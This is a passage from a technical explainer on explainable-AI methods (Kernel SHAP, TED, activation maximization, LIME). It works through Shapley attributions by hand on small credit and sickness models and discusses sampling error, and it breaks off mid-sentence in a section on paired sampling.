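# Kernel SHAP, Teaching Explanations for Decisions and activation maximization: what each reveals about a trained model

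## What the three methods explain

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what models do. The field exists because many models that work well, especially neural networks, are too complicated for anyone to follow by reading them, yet banks, hospitals and courts use them in decisions about people. Three of its methods are Kernel SHAP, activation maximization and Teaching Explanations for Decisions (TED). Kernel SHAP splits one prediction into shares, one for each piece of information the model received. Activation maximization searches for an input that makes a chosen part of a neural network respond strongly. Both work on models that are already trained. TED trains a model to output a reason with each decision, so it has to be built in from the beginning.

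Lending is a convenient example, partly because it is already regulated. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021) cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as rules that require information about the reasoning behind decisions, including automated ones. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant whose file lists her salary, her existing debt, her years in her present job and the number of payments she has missed.

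### Features, layers and scores

Each of those input variables is called a feature. In a model that classifies photographs, each pixel is a feature. The model is a mathematical function that turns features into an output, which in lending leads to a decision to approve or deny. During training, an algorithm goes through past applications with known outcomes and adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match those outcomes well. The weights then stay fixed, so every new application goes through the same function.

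A neural network is a model that computes in stages called layers, each made up of many neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a single number, its activation. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, have copies of the same neuron at every position in the image, and these copies together form a channel. "Unit" can mean a single neuron or a channel. People usually define a channel's activation as the average over all positions.

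The layers of an image network fall roughly into two groups. As Christoph Molnar describes in *Learned Features*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, the first convolutional layers come to detect edges and simple textures, later ones more complex patterns, and the last ones objects or parts of objects. These are the feature extraction layers. The classification layers come after them and connect the detected patterns to the classes, such as "bee" or "pineapple". A lending network can have the same arrangement, though its patterns are harder to picture: a unit halfway through might respond to heavy debt combined with a short time in the job. (The vocabulary is unfortunate here. In "feature extraction" and "feature visualization" the word means a learned pattern, and everywhere else it means an input variable.)

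The network's final output is one score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that a class can therefore have a high probability either because its own score is high or only because the other scores are low. Our applicant's "deny" class might have a probability near one for either reason. Explaining the probability is therefore different from explaining the score, and it is useful to check which one an explanation covers.

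### Three questions about one refusal

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed Kernel SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* as a way to explain which features moved a single prediction of any model. It assigns each feature a positive or negative number, called an attribution. For the applicant, debt might push the prediction strongly towards denial, her short time in the job might push it less strongly in the same direction, and her salary might push it towards approval. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for her and its average output over a set of reference applicants, so they explain why she scored differently from those applicants. Each attribution estimates a Shapley value, which is a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added.

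Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, imagine an applicant, Bob, who wants to know why a bank refused him and what he could change to get a different answer. They choose a contrastive method for him, which looks for what was enough to produce the decision and what would have to be absent from his profile. Attributions address only the first half of Bob's question. They divide the prediction among the features, and a feature with a large share may not be one he could change enough to reverse the decision.

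TED predicts which of the reasons that people taught the model goes with a given decision. Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019) compare it to training a new loan officer. The supervisor shows the newcomer past applications, the right action for each, and the reason, such as "insufficient salary" or "too much existing debt". A TED training example also has three parts: the features X, the decision Y and an explanation label E. The simplest version merges Y and E into one label and trains an ordinary learning algorithm to predict it from X. An applicant might then receive the decision "deny" with the explanation "too much existing debt".

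The model can only output reasons that appeared in its training data, but those reasons don't have to refer to any particular feature. For example, Hind and colleagues include the reason "loan information is not trustworthy", which a loan officer understands immediately and a list of attributions over salary and debt could not express.

Activation maximization searches for the input that most strongly activates a given unit, so it isn't specific to our applicant. The researcher picks a unit, starts from a random input, and changes that input step by step in whatever direction raises the unit's activation (gradient ascent), keeping the weights frozen. Nearly all the work concerns images, where the result is a synthetic picture. Molnar points out that the same search is technically possible in a credit-default network. It would produce a made-up applicant, whose combination of feature values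 activates the unit more strongly than any other the search tried. No real person may have that combination.

### One prediction or one part

Kernel SHAP and TED each produce an explanation for a single application, which the literature calls a local explanation. The opposite term, global, fits activation maximization badly, although Arya and colleagues apply it to the visualization of neural networks. They define a global explanation as one that describes the behaviour of the entire model, and Phillips and colleagues expect one to approximate the model as a whole. But a synthetic input describes only one unit. Inception V1, a well-known image network, has over 5,000 channels in nine convolutional layers by Molnar's count, so even a complete gallery would contain thousands of pictures and would not show how the channels work together.

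*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) separates research on what in an example caused a response (attribution) from research on what a part of the network responds to (feature visualization). In the loan case, suppose activation maximization shows that some unit responds most to heavy debt combined with a new job. Whether that unit contributed to this refusal depends on how active it was on this file and what the later layers did with its activation, and the synthetic applicant contains neither piece of information.

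It is easier to go from explanations of individual predictions to a description of the model's overall behavior than the other way around. An analyst can compute attributions for thousands of applicants and look for regularities. In *Methods Overview*, another chapter of the same book, Molnar notes that SHAP includes global summaries of this kind.

### After training or during it

Kernel SHAP and activation maximization are post hoc methods, meaning they work on a finished model without changing it. A bank could apply them to a model it has used for years. To use Teaching Explanations for Decisions (TED), the bank would have to collect reasons for past decisions and train a new model, and any explanations would concern the new model, not the old one.

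TED builds explanations into training, but this does not make the model itself readable, and the usual categories make the two easy to confuse. Molnar uses "interpretability by design" to mean restricting the learning algorithm to models that people can inspect, such as a logistic regression or a short decision tree. TED imposes no such restriction, and Hind and colleagues present it as compatible with any supervised classification algorithm, including neural networks. Arya and colleagues, several of whom also worked on TED, call this sort of model self-explaining and add that it may not be directly interpretable. Yet in their software toolkit, AI Explainability 360, they group the TED code with directly interpretable models, apparently because that group contains everything in the toolkit that trains a model from labelled data.

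*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) calls a method intrinsic when the explanation is part of the model's own computation. This definition does not settle how to classify TED either. A TED model computes its reason, but training only pushes it to match the reasons that people supplied, and the calculation it uses to do so can be as opaque as in any other network.

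### What each method needs

According to the SHAP software library's documentation, Kernel SHAP needs only a function that takes rows of feature values and returns the model's outputs, plus a background dataset. The background data are needed because most models cannot run with a feature left out. To treat the applicant's debt as missing, the program replaces it with debt figures from the background rows and measures how the output changes. An outside auditor could do this without seeing the model's weights if the bank let the auditor submit invented applications and returned the results.

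The choice of background rows helps determine what the attributions explain. Molnar notes that attribution methods of this type allow comparisons with different subsets of the data. If the background rows include all applicants, the attributions explain why this woman did worse than the average applicant. If the rows include only approved customers, they explain why she did worse than the people who got loans. A feature can matter a good deal in one comparison and hardly at all in the other.

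TED requires people to attach explanation labels to the training examples. Hind and colleagues concede that this is hard to do afterwards, when whoever made a decision may have left or may have forgotten why. The labels also need consistent wording, since "insufficient salary" and "salary too low" would count as different reasons. TED also requires control over training, but not access to the model's internals.

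Activation maximization needs no data, because the search can start from random noise, but it does need gradients. These measure, for each feature, how much the unit's activation would change if that feature changed slightly. Computing them requires access to the network's weights and inner layers, which a bank's supplier may well refuse. Kernel SHAP and TED both work with random forests, but activation maximization doesn't, because a random forest sends each applicant through hundreds of yes-or-no splits and so has no useful gradients.

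### Faithful and useful

People want an explanation to be true of the model and to help them, and they often assume that one brings the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other.

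Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the supposedly important words in a text. When the model's answer is right, the system highlights random content words. When the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find highlighted content words more sensible, so they trust the model more when it is right and do better at their task. The explanations help users even though all of them are false. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the case is extreme, but it shows that better performance by users is no evidence of faithfulness.

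An explanation can also be faithful but impossible to understand. A complete printout of a network's arithmetic for one applicant would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it, because a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications. Phillips and colleagues make the same distinction in different terms. They call an explanation "meaningful" if its intended audience understands it, and say it has "explanation accuracy" if it correctly reflects how the system produced its output. They treat both as separate from the accuracy of the decision. For example, a bank's model can wrongly refuse a good customer, and a faithful explanation of that mistake may be especially useful to the bank.

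This is also why an explanation can look odd and still be faithful. Innani and colleagues distinguish whether a highlighted region of a tissue slide influences the prediction, which one can test by covering it up, from whether the highlighting makes sense to a pathologist. Highlighting at the edge of the slide makes no medical sense, but if covering the edge changes the diagnosis, the highlighting correctly shows what influenced the model, and the problem is in the model. Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because people end up judging explanations by what the model should have done.

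Most of the harm comes from explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that they can deceive users about how a model behaves. Suppose the lending model had relied on the number of missed payments, but the applicant was given the reason "too much existing debt". She would understand that reason and might sensibly pay off some of her debt, and the model might refuse her again.

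Faithfulness is harder to test, because there is no record of the model's true reasoning to compare an explanation with. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and will fail on some inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a later paper that adopts this view, adds that a check is useful only if the explanation could fail it. One such check is to randomize the model's weights. If a method's output stays the same afterwards, the method was not explaining that model. Researchers can choose from many checks, but these rest on different assumptions, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) their results can differ between tasks or models.

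## Kernel SHAP worked by hand on a small credit model

When a model has only two or three features, anyone can do the whole Kernel SHAP calculation on paper and compare the attributions with everything the model does. Lundberg and Lee invented such a model, which gives a patient a sickness score of 0 for neither fever nor cough, 5 for exactly one, and 2 for both. Adding the second symptom lowers the score, which makes little medical sense but makes each symptom's effect depend on the other. The prediction to explain is the score of 2 for a patient with both symptoms.

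### Two symptoms, four coalitions

A coalition is a subset of the features whose values are treated as known, while the rest are treated as missing. With two symptoms, fever and cough, the four coalitions are neither, fever alone, cough alone, and both. The word comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group of players should divide what they earn together. A value function v gives the amount v(S) that each coalition S could earn by itself. In Kernel SHAP, the features are the players, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, define v(S) as the model's mean output when the missing values are filled in from the background data.

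Suppose the background data consist of one patient with no symptoms. Then v is 0 for the empty coalition, 5 for fever alone, 5 for cough alone and 2 for both.

A feature's marginal contribution is the change in v when that feature joins a coalition. Fever contributes +5 if it joins the empty coalition, but −3 if cough is already there. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages these contributions over all orders in which the features could join. With two symptoms there are two orders, so fever gets (5 − 3)/2 = 1. Cough gets 1 by the same calculation.

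For M features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i.

So the explanation for this patient is "fever +1, cough +1", and the two attributions add up to the score of 2. Without the fever, the score would rise from 2 to 5, rather than fall by one point as the attribution might suggest. Fever's +1 is the average of two contributions, +5 and −3.

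### The same numbers from a regression

Kernel SHAP reaches these values without going through the orders. It fits a simple model to the coalition values, which Lundberg and Lee call the explanation model:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M.

Each z is 1 if the coalition contains that feature and 0 if it does not. The coefficients φ₁ to φ_M are the attributions. The explanation model is additive, meaning that each feature adds the same amount whichever other features are present. Most models worth explaining don't behave like that, so g usually cannot match all the coalition values, and the regression has to decide which misses matter most. It minimizes the sum of the squared misses, each multiplied by a weight that depends only on the coalition's size s:

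weight(s) = (M − 1) / (C(M, s) · s · (M − s)).

C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. This weighting is the Shapley kernel. Lundberg and Lee prove in their second theorem that the best-fitting coefficients are the Shapley values when the regression uses these weights and no penalty.

For the empty coalition s is 0, and for the full one M − s is 0, so the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. Any error at either coalition would make the total error infinite, so g has to match both exactly. This means that φ₀ must equal v of the empty coalition, and that φ₀ plus all the attributions must equal v of the full coalition, which is the model's actual output. The second constraint is why the attributions always add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. A program can enforce both constraints without using infinite weights by fixing φ₀, writing one attribution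 as the required total minus the others, and fitting what remains.

For the sickness score φ₀ is 0 and the attributions a (fever) and b (cough) must add up to 2. The single-symptom coalitions each have weight 1/(2 · 1 · 1) = 1/2. The regression therefore minimizes

½(5 − a)² + ½(5 − b)², with b = 2 − a,

and the minimum is at a = 1, b = 1. The fitted values are 0, 1, 1 and 2, while the real ones are 0, 5, 5 and 2. The explanation model is exactly right at the two coalitions it was forced to match and wrong by 4 at both of the others. Nothing in the pair of attributions (1, 1) reveals this, which limits what a reader can infer from them about how the model behaves.

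Lundberg and Lee offer an intuition for why a regression can reproduce an average over orders. A Shapley value is a difference between means, and least squares gives the mean as the best single estimate for a set of numbers. The regression then needs weights that produce the right means. Lundberg and Lee note that work in econometrics had already described Shapley values as the solution of an equivalent constrained minimization.

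### Would people divide the credit this way?

Lundberg and Lee asked 30 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to divide the sickness score of 2 between the two symptoms. A second group of 52 read a story about three men who earned money according to the best quiz score any of them achieved. The men got five, four and zero questions right, so the profit was $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Either of the first two men could have earned the first $4 alone, so they split it equally, and the first man gets the fifth dollar because only he could add it.

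Lundberg and Lee found that in both tests the most common human answer agreed much better with the Shapley values than with the output of rival methods. They explicitly assumed that a good explanation of a model should match the one given by people who understand the model. Their tests therefore check whether explanations are plausible, not whether they are faithful. For example, the most common answer for the sickness score, one point for each symptom, gives little information about what happens when a symptom goes away.

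The first result also has a simpler explanation. The two symptoms are interchangeable, so splitting the total in half gives the Shapley values, and the sickness test doesn't show whether people used Shapley reasoning or just split equally. People do tend to split things equally. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) showed impartial participants what each subgroup of three recipients could have earned, then asked them to divide money among the three. When the recipients were interchangeable, nearly everyone chose equal shares.

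The story of the three men can distinguish Shapley values from an equal split, which would give each man $1.67. But it is one example, and de Clippel and Rozen found a weaker pull towards the Shapley value across several unequal games. In one, three musicians earn $900 as a trio. As duos, the first and second could earn $800, the first and third $600, and the second and third $400, and nobody can perform alone. The Shapley values are $400, $300 and $200. On average, participants' choices in the main experiment fitted a mixture of equal shares and Shapley values, with a weight of about 37% on the Shapley values. In the version with musicians, that weight was about 1.5 times as large, which would put the average division near $355, $300 and $245. Participants also tended to give something to recipients who added nothing to any group, whereas the Shapley value gives them zero. They were deciding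 what would be fair, which isn't quite the same as explaining an output, so this is only indirect evidence about explanations. Still, it makes the general claim that Shapley values match human intuition look too strong.

One of the paper's reviewers had a similar worry. In the reviews published by the conference, NIPS (2017), the first reviewer called the claim of superiority contentious and wrote that the test cases had been chosen to favor SHAP. The reviewer later added that the authors had addressed the concerns, though both cases stayed in the paper.

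### A credit model with three features

A slightly larger model shows how the calculation works when the features are not all alike. It scores credit risk from three yes-or-no features: D is 1 for an applicant with high debt, I is 1 if a lender has recently made an inquiry into the applicant's credit file, and H is 1 if the credit history is short. The risk score is

f = max(0, 2D + I + H − 2).

High debt adds two points and each of the other two risk factors adds one. The score is the number of points above two, or 0 if there are two or fewer. A single neuron can do the same arithmetic. We want to explain the score of an applicant with all three risk factors, (1, 1, 1), which is 2. The baseline is an applicant with none of them, (0, 0, 0), whose score is 0.

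Three features give eight coalitions. Features in a coalition keep the applicant's value of 1, and the others take the baseline value of 0.

| Coalition | Input (D, I, H) | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| debt | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| inquiry | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| history | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| debt, inquiry | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| debt, history | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| inquiry, history | (0, 1, 1) | 0 |
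| all three | (1, 1, 1) | 2 |

Debt raises the score only when combined with at least one of the other two features, which have no effect without debt. The three features can join in six orders, and each row of the next table shows what each feature contributes when it joins.

| Order | Debt | Inquiry | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| debt, inquiry, history | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| debt, history, inquiry | 0 | 1 | 1 |
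| inquiry, debt, history | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| inquiry, history, debt | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| history, debt, inquiry | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| history, inquiry, debt | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every row adds up to 2, so the averages do too. The attributions are 1 for debt and 0.5 each for the inquiry and the short history. Debt's contribution ranges from 0 to 2 depending on when it is added. The inquiry contributes either 0 or 1 in each row, which averages to 0.5.

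The regression gives the same result. With M = 3, the kernel weight is 2/(3 · 1 · 2) = 1/3 for a coalition of one feature and 2/(3 · 2 · 1) = 1/3 for a coalition of two. All six coalitions between the empty and the full one therefore have the same weight, which can be ignored. The attributions are a for debt, b for the inquiry and c for the history. The constraints are φ₀ = 0 and a + b + c = 2.

For the three single-feature coalitions the real value is 0, so the explanation model misses by a, b and c. For debt with inquiry it gives a + b where the real value is 1. Since a + b equals 2 − c, the miss is 1 − c. In the same way, the miss for debt with history is 1 − b, and the miss for inquiry with history is 2 − a. The sum of squares then separates into one part for each feature:

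[a² + (2 − a)²] + [b² + (1 − b)²] + [c² + (1 − c)²].

The first part is smallest at a = 1, and the other two at b = 0.5 and c = 0.5. These values add up to 2, so they satisfy the constraint and are the solution. In other models the separate minima may not add up to the required total, and the constraint then shifts all of them. Here, a is the average of 0 and 2, which are debt's contributions when it joins first and when it joins last.

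The fitted model is too high for all six of the coalitions it was not required to match exactly. The error is 1 for debt alone and for inquiry with history, and 0.5 for the other four. The fitted model has to rise from 0 to 2 by adding a fixed amount for each feature, whereas the real model stays at 0 for the first two points and only then rises.

With three features, there are only eight coalitions, so evaluating all of them is easy. With twenty, there are more than a million, so the software usually evaluates a sample, which adds sampling error to the attributions.

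### What the uniqueness theorem settles

The 2 points could be divided in other ways. Lundberg and Lee defend the Shapley values by proving that, among additive explanation models, only the one that uses these values satisfies three properties they consider desirable.

Local accuracy requires φ₀ and the attributions to add up to the model's output for the case being explained. For the applicant, the sum is 0 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.

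Missingness requires that a feature absent from the case get an attribution of zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) restates this for models with a baseline, where a feature whose value equals its baseline value gets zero. An applicant with high debt and a short history but no recent inquiry has a risk score of 1. The inquiry feature gets 0, and debt and history get 0.5 each.

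Consistency requires that if a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition in a second model as it did in the first, its attribution must not fall. Suppose the bank changes the credit model so that debt counts for three points instead of two. Debt now contributes more to every coalition, and its Shapley value rises from 1 to 2, while the other two features' values stay at 0.5. Explanations that showed debt mattering less after this change would be confusing.

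The theorem isn't quite right as stated. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a University of Amsterdam bachelor's thesis (van Batenburg, 2025), gives a counterexample that we can reproduce with the credit model. If we always use a single order, here inquiry, debt, history, instead of averaging over all six, the attributions are 1 for debt, 0 for the inquiry and 1 for the history, which add up to 2. An absent feature gets nothing. If a feature's contribution to every coalition grows, so does the one contribution that this rule uses. All three properties hold, yet the attributions differ from the Shapley values.

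This rule lacks symmetry. The inquiry and the short history play identical roles in the formula, but one gets nothing and the other gets a full point because of their positions in the chosen order. Lundberg and Lee had argued that symmetry follows from consistency and could be left out. Van Batenburg shows that it does not follow, and proves that the Shapley values are the only solution once symmetry is also required. The thesis also fixes two smaller faults. The printed formula counts all features instead of only those present in the case, so the attributions can fail to add up when features are absent. The original proof of the regression theorem replaces the infinite weights with a large number and lets it grow, without showing that the best fit behaves properly in the limit. The first NIPS reviewer had already called that proof incomplete. None of this changes the numbers for the applicant,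 who has all three features.

Which properties to require is still a choice. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, start from a different classical list, which includes the rule that attributions for the sum of two value functions must equal the sum of the separate attributions. They point out that the Shapley value is the only solution that satisfies the whole list, and that dropping any one rule allows others. Their larger objection is that these properties need not match what people want from an explanation. The applicant might well care less about whether the shares add up to 2 than about the fact that her inquiry and short history would have been harmless without the debt, which no set of three shares can express.

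Lundberg and Lee also state the theorem for a given value function, with a fixed rule for turning coalitions into model inputs, and Sarpong and Commey stress that the uniqueness result leaves the choice of that rule open. They illustrate this by changing the baseline of a two-feature model, and the same can be done with the credit model. If the baseline applicant also has high debt but neither of the other risk factors, (1, 0, 0), the baseline score is still 0. But debt is now the same for both applicants and gets 0, while the inquiry and the history get 1 each. The model and its prediction haven't changed, and both sets of attributions satisfy every property on the list. The first set compares the applicant with someone who has no risk factors, and the second compares her with someone who shares her debt. Other value functions fill in missing features with values that are likely given the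 known ones, rather than with a fixed baseline, which matters when features are correlated.

The new baseline also gives a small version of the example that the NIPS reviewer used to challenge the appeal to human intuition. The reviewer described a neuron in an image network that outputs zero because the image does not match its pattern well enough. A person might say that no pixel mattered, but SHAP may give positive values to pixels that resemble the pattern and negative values to the rest. In the credit model, take an applicant with a recent inquiry and a short history but no high debt, (0, 1, 1). Her score and that of the baseline (1, 0, 0) are both 0, yet the attributions are −1 for debt and +0.5 for each of the others. They do describe something real, since the inquiry and the short history would have raised her score if she had also had the baseline's debt. But a loan officer who saw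 two scores of zero would probably think there was nothing to explain.

### How LIME weights the coalitions

The Shapley kernel replaced a weighting from an older method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which also switches features on and off, records the model's outputs and fits a weighted linear model to them. It aims to describe the model in the neighborhood of one input, so it gives altered inputs close to the original a high weight and distant ones a low weight. The formula is

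weight = exp(−D² / σ²),

where D is the distance from the original input and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls. For inputs described only by which features are on, the ordinary squared distance is simply the number of features switched off.

LIME's weights therefore rise steadily as a coalition approaches the full set. The Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a coalition with one feature has the same weight as a coalition with all features but one. Both have far more weight than mid-sized coalitions. With 15 features, a coalition of one has 1,716 times the weight of a coalition of seven. Much of that gap exists because there are 6,435 coalitions of seven and only 15 of one. Together, the coalitions of seven have a quarter of the total weight of the single-feature coalitions.

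The Shapley kernel has no width to set, but LIME's user or programmer has to pick one. According to *s-LIME* (2022), the version of LIME for tabular data uses 0.75 without any explanation. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) gives the default as the square root of the product of 0.75 and the number of features, which is 1.5 for three features. The next table shows the results of using each width in the formula of Ribeiro and colleagues and fitting a plain weighted regression to all the coalitions of the two small models. The LIME software also draws random samples and can limit the number of features in the explanation, so its output would differ somewhat.

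| Kernel | Debt | Inquiry, history (each) | Fitted score for the applicant (true: 2) | Fitted score for the baseline (true: 0) | Fever, cough (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| LIME, width 0.75 | 1.71 | 0.86 | 1.96 | −1.46 | −1.84 |
| LIME, width 1.5 | 1.22 | 0.61 | 1.69 | −0.74 | +0.13 |
| LIME, extremely wide | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

An extremely wide kernel weights all coalitions equally. In these two models it gives the same coefficients as the Shapley kernel, though that is not true in general. The fitted score for the applicant is still 1.5 instead of 2, because the regression is not constrained to match the model there. Lundberg and Lee criticized LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb. They argued that such weights do not recover the Shapley values, so the explanation must violate local accuracy or consistency.

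More seriously, the last column shows that each symptom lowers the sickness score with a width of 0.75 but raises it slightly with a width of 1.5. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* calls such sign reversals worrying because a user who trusts the explanation would draw opposite conclusions depending on a setting that few people look at. It recommends a large width. Very small widths cause a different problem. When *s-LIME* used a width of 0.1 to explain a random forest trained on wine data, LIME returned zero for every feature, presumably because almost none of the altered inputs had noticeable weight.

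Still, the negative sign at width 0.75 correctly reflects that this patient's score would go up if one symptom disappeared, which the Shapley values of +1 don't show. The narrow kernel gives most weight to coalitions close to the patient as she is, while the Shapley kernel gives equal weight to those that resemble the baseline. Similarly, in the credit model, the applicant's risk score would fall by 2 if she paid off her debt and nothing else changed. LIME's coefficient of 1.71 is closer to that than the Shapley value of 1.

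## Kernel SHAP with a limited number of model calls

Exact attributions quickly become impractical, because every extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. If a bank records 20 features per applicant, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 coalitions, and each one requires a model call for every background row. With 100 background rows, explaining one prediction exactly takes almost 105 million calls, or 29 hours at a millisecond per call.

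By default, the SHAP library evaluates only 2M + 2,048 coalitions, where M is the number of features. For 20 features, that means 2,088 coalitions, about 0.2% of the total, and 208,800 model calls, which take about three and a half minutes. With 11 features or fewer, the default covers every coalition, so the attributions have no sampling error.

Using fewer background rows also saves time. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the documentation of a library that builds on the SHAP code, describes a warning that appears above 300 rows and an option to replace the rows with a smaller set, which can change the attributions.

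### Drawing coalitions and fitting the regression

The basic algorithm draws coalitions at random with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel. Suppose it draws the coalition of salary, debt and missed payments. It makes 100 copies of the applicant's file and replaces the other 17 values in each copy with those from a different background row. The mean of the model's 100 outputs is v for this coalition.

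The program then fits the additive explanation model to the sampled coalitions. They all count equally in this regression, because the sampling has already favored the ones with high kernel weights. Covert and Lee give the solution as a formula. Let z be the column of zeros and ones that describes a coalition, A the average of zzᵀ over the sample, and b the average of z · (v(z) − v(∅)). The entries of A are the shares of sampled coalitions that contain each feature or each pair of features, and b records how the output varies with the features present. If the attributions must add up to Δ, then

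φ = A⁻¹(b − λ1), with λ = (1ᵀA⁻¹b − Δ) / (1ᵀA⁻¹1),

where the bold-looking 1 in φ and λ stands for a column of ones. Without the λ term this would be the ordinary least-squares solution. The λ term shifts it until the attributions have the right sum.

The SHAP library refines this procedure by including all coalitions of a given size if the budget allows and by pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the omitted features (Musco and Witter, 2024, *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*). With 20 features, 40 coalitions contain one feature or all but one, and another 380 contain two or all but two. The default budget covers all of these and leaves 1,668 evaluations for the other 1,048,154 coalitions.

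Since version 0.47.0, the library has by default selected the top ten features for the regression and given the rest an attribution of zero. At least ten of our applicant's 20 features would therefore get zero, whether or not they affected the prediction. The theorem that the regression yields Shapley values assumes no such selection, so anyone who wants estimates for all 20 has to turn the selection off.

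### Bias and variance

Because the coalitions are random, two runs on the same applicant can give different attributions. Bias is the difference between the true Shapley values and the average result of many runs. Variance measures how much the runs scatter around that average. Covert and Lee measured both by explaining one prediction from a census-income dataset 250 times, and found that nearly all of the error came from variance.

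They also constructed an unbiased version of Kernel SHAP. The long-run value of A does not depend on the model, so this version calculates it exactly and estimates only b from the sample. Across four datasets, it needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy. A likely reason is that the original computes A and b from the same coalitions, so their random errors partly cancel. For example, if the value function is purely additive, the original is exact once it has enough different coalitions, while the unbiased version still has sampling noise.

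Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, point out that the original Kernel SHAP estimator cannot be strictly unbiased, because a random sample may contain too few different coalitions to determine the attributions. This hardly matters with thousands of samples and 20 features. More usefully, they prove that the standard deviation of the estimates shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as Covert and Lee had conjectured, so halving the error takes four times as many coalitions. In a four-feature example with 1,000 repetitions, their formula matched the observed spread well even with only 256 sampled coalitions.

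### When to stop sampling

A fixed default like 2,088 samples does not suit every model. Covert and Lee propose sampling until the largest standard deviation among the attributions falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. To estimate the standard deviation for the original algorithm, they split off several small independent samples, compute attributions from each, and scale the variance between these attributions down to the full sample size.

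The square-root rule then gives a forecast of how many coalitions are needed. Suppose that after 2,000 coalitions the applicant's attributions range from −0.3 to 0.5, and the least certain one has a standard deviation of 0.02. That is 2.5% of the range, so reaching 1% takes 2.5² = 6.25 times as many coalitions, or 12,500. With 100 background rows, that is 1.25 million model calls. In Covert and Lee's tests, such forecasts were too high on average early in a run and became more accurate as more coalitions were sampled.

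The same standard deviations provide confidence intervals, which matter most when two attributions are close. If debt gets 0.31 and salary 0.29, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, the bank has no good basis for telling the applicant that debt mattered more. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) estimates the uncertainty for a version that never draws the same coalition twice. That version was about as accurate as an existing method that allows repeats, so the main gain is in the variance estimates.

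### Why pairing coalitions helps

Pairing was the most effective of Covert and Lee's changes. Without it, the original algorithm needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy, with an average of about nine times across the four datasets.

The three-feature credit model illustrates the effect of pairing. Its score is one point if high debt and the recent inquiry are both present, plus one point if high debt and the short history are both present. The exact attributions were 1 for debt and 0.5 for each of the others. Suppose we can evaluate only four of the six coalitions between the empty and the full one. If we choose the three single features and debt together with the inquiry, the regression gives 0.6 for debt, 0.6 for the inquiry and 0.8 for the history, which ranks the history first.

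If we instead choose debt alone, inquiry alone and their complements, the sum of squared errors is

a² + (2 − a)² + b² + (1 − b)².

This is smallest at a = 1 and b = 0.5, which leaves c = 0.5, so all three attributions are exact. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that any M − 1 linearly independent coalitions and their complements give exact attributions when the value function involves interactions of at most two features. The guarantee does not extend to three-way interactions. If the model gave one point only when all three risk factors were present, the exact attribution for each would be a third of a point, but the same two pairs would give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

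*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) extends the result to arbitrary value functions. The method fits a polynomial in place of the additive model. For each pair of features, a second-order polynomial has an extra coefficient that counts only when both are present. To get attributions, the method splits each of these coefficients equally between the two features. In the credit model, debt gets half a point each from its interactions with the inquiry and the history.

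Ordinary Kernel SHAP with paired sampling provably gives exactly the same attributions as this second-order fit on the same coalitions, provided there are enough coalitions to determine the polynomial. With 20 features, pairing therefore has the same effect as including 190 extra coefficients, without the work of fitting them.

The underlying reason appears in a paper from February 2026 by Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Writing Sᶜ for the complement of S, we can split any value function into an odd and an even part:

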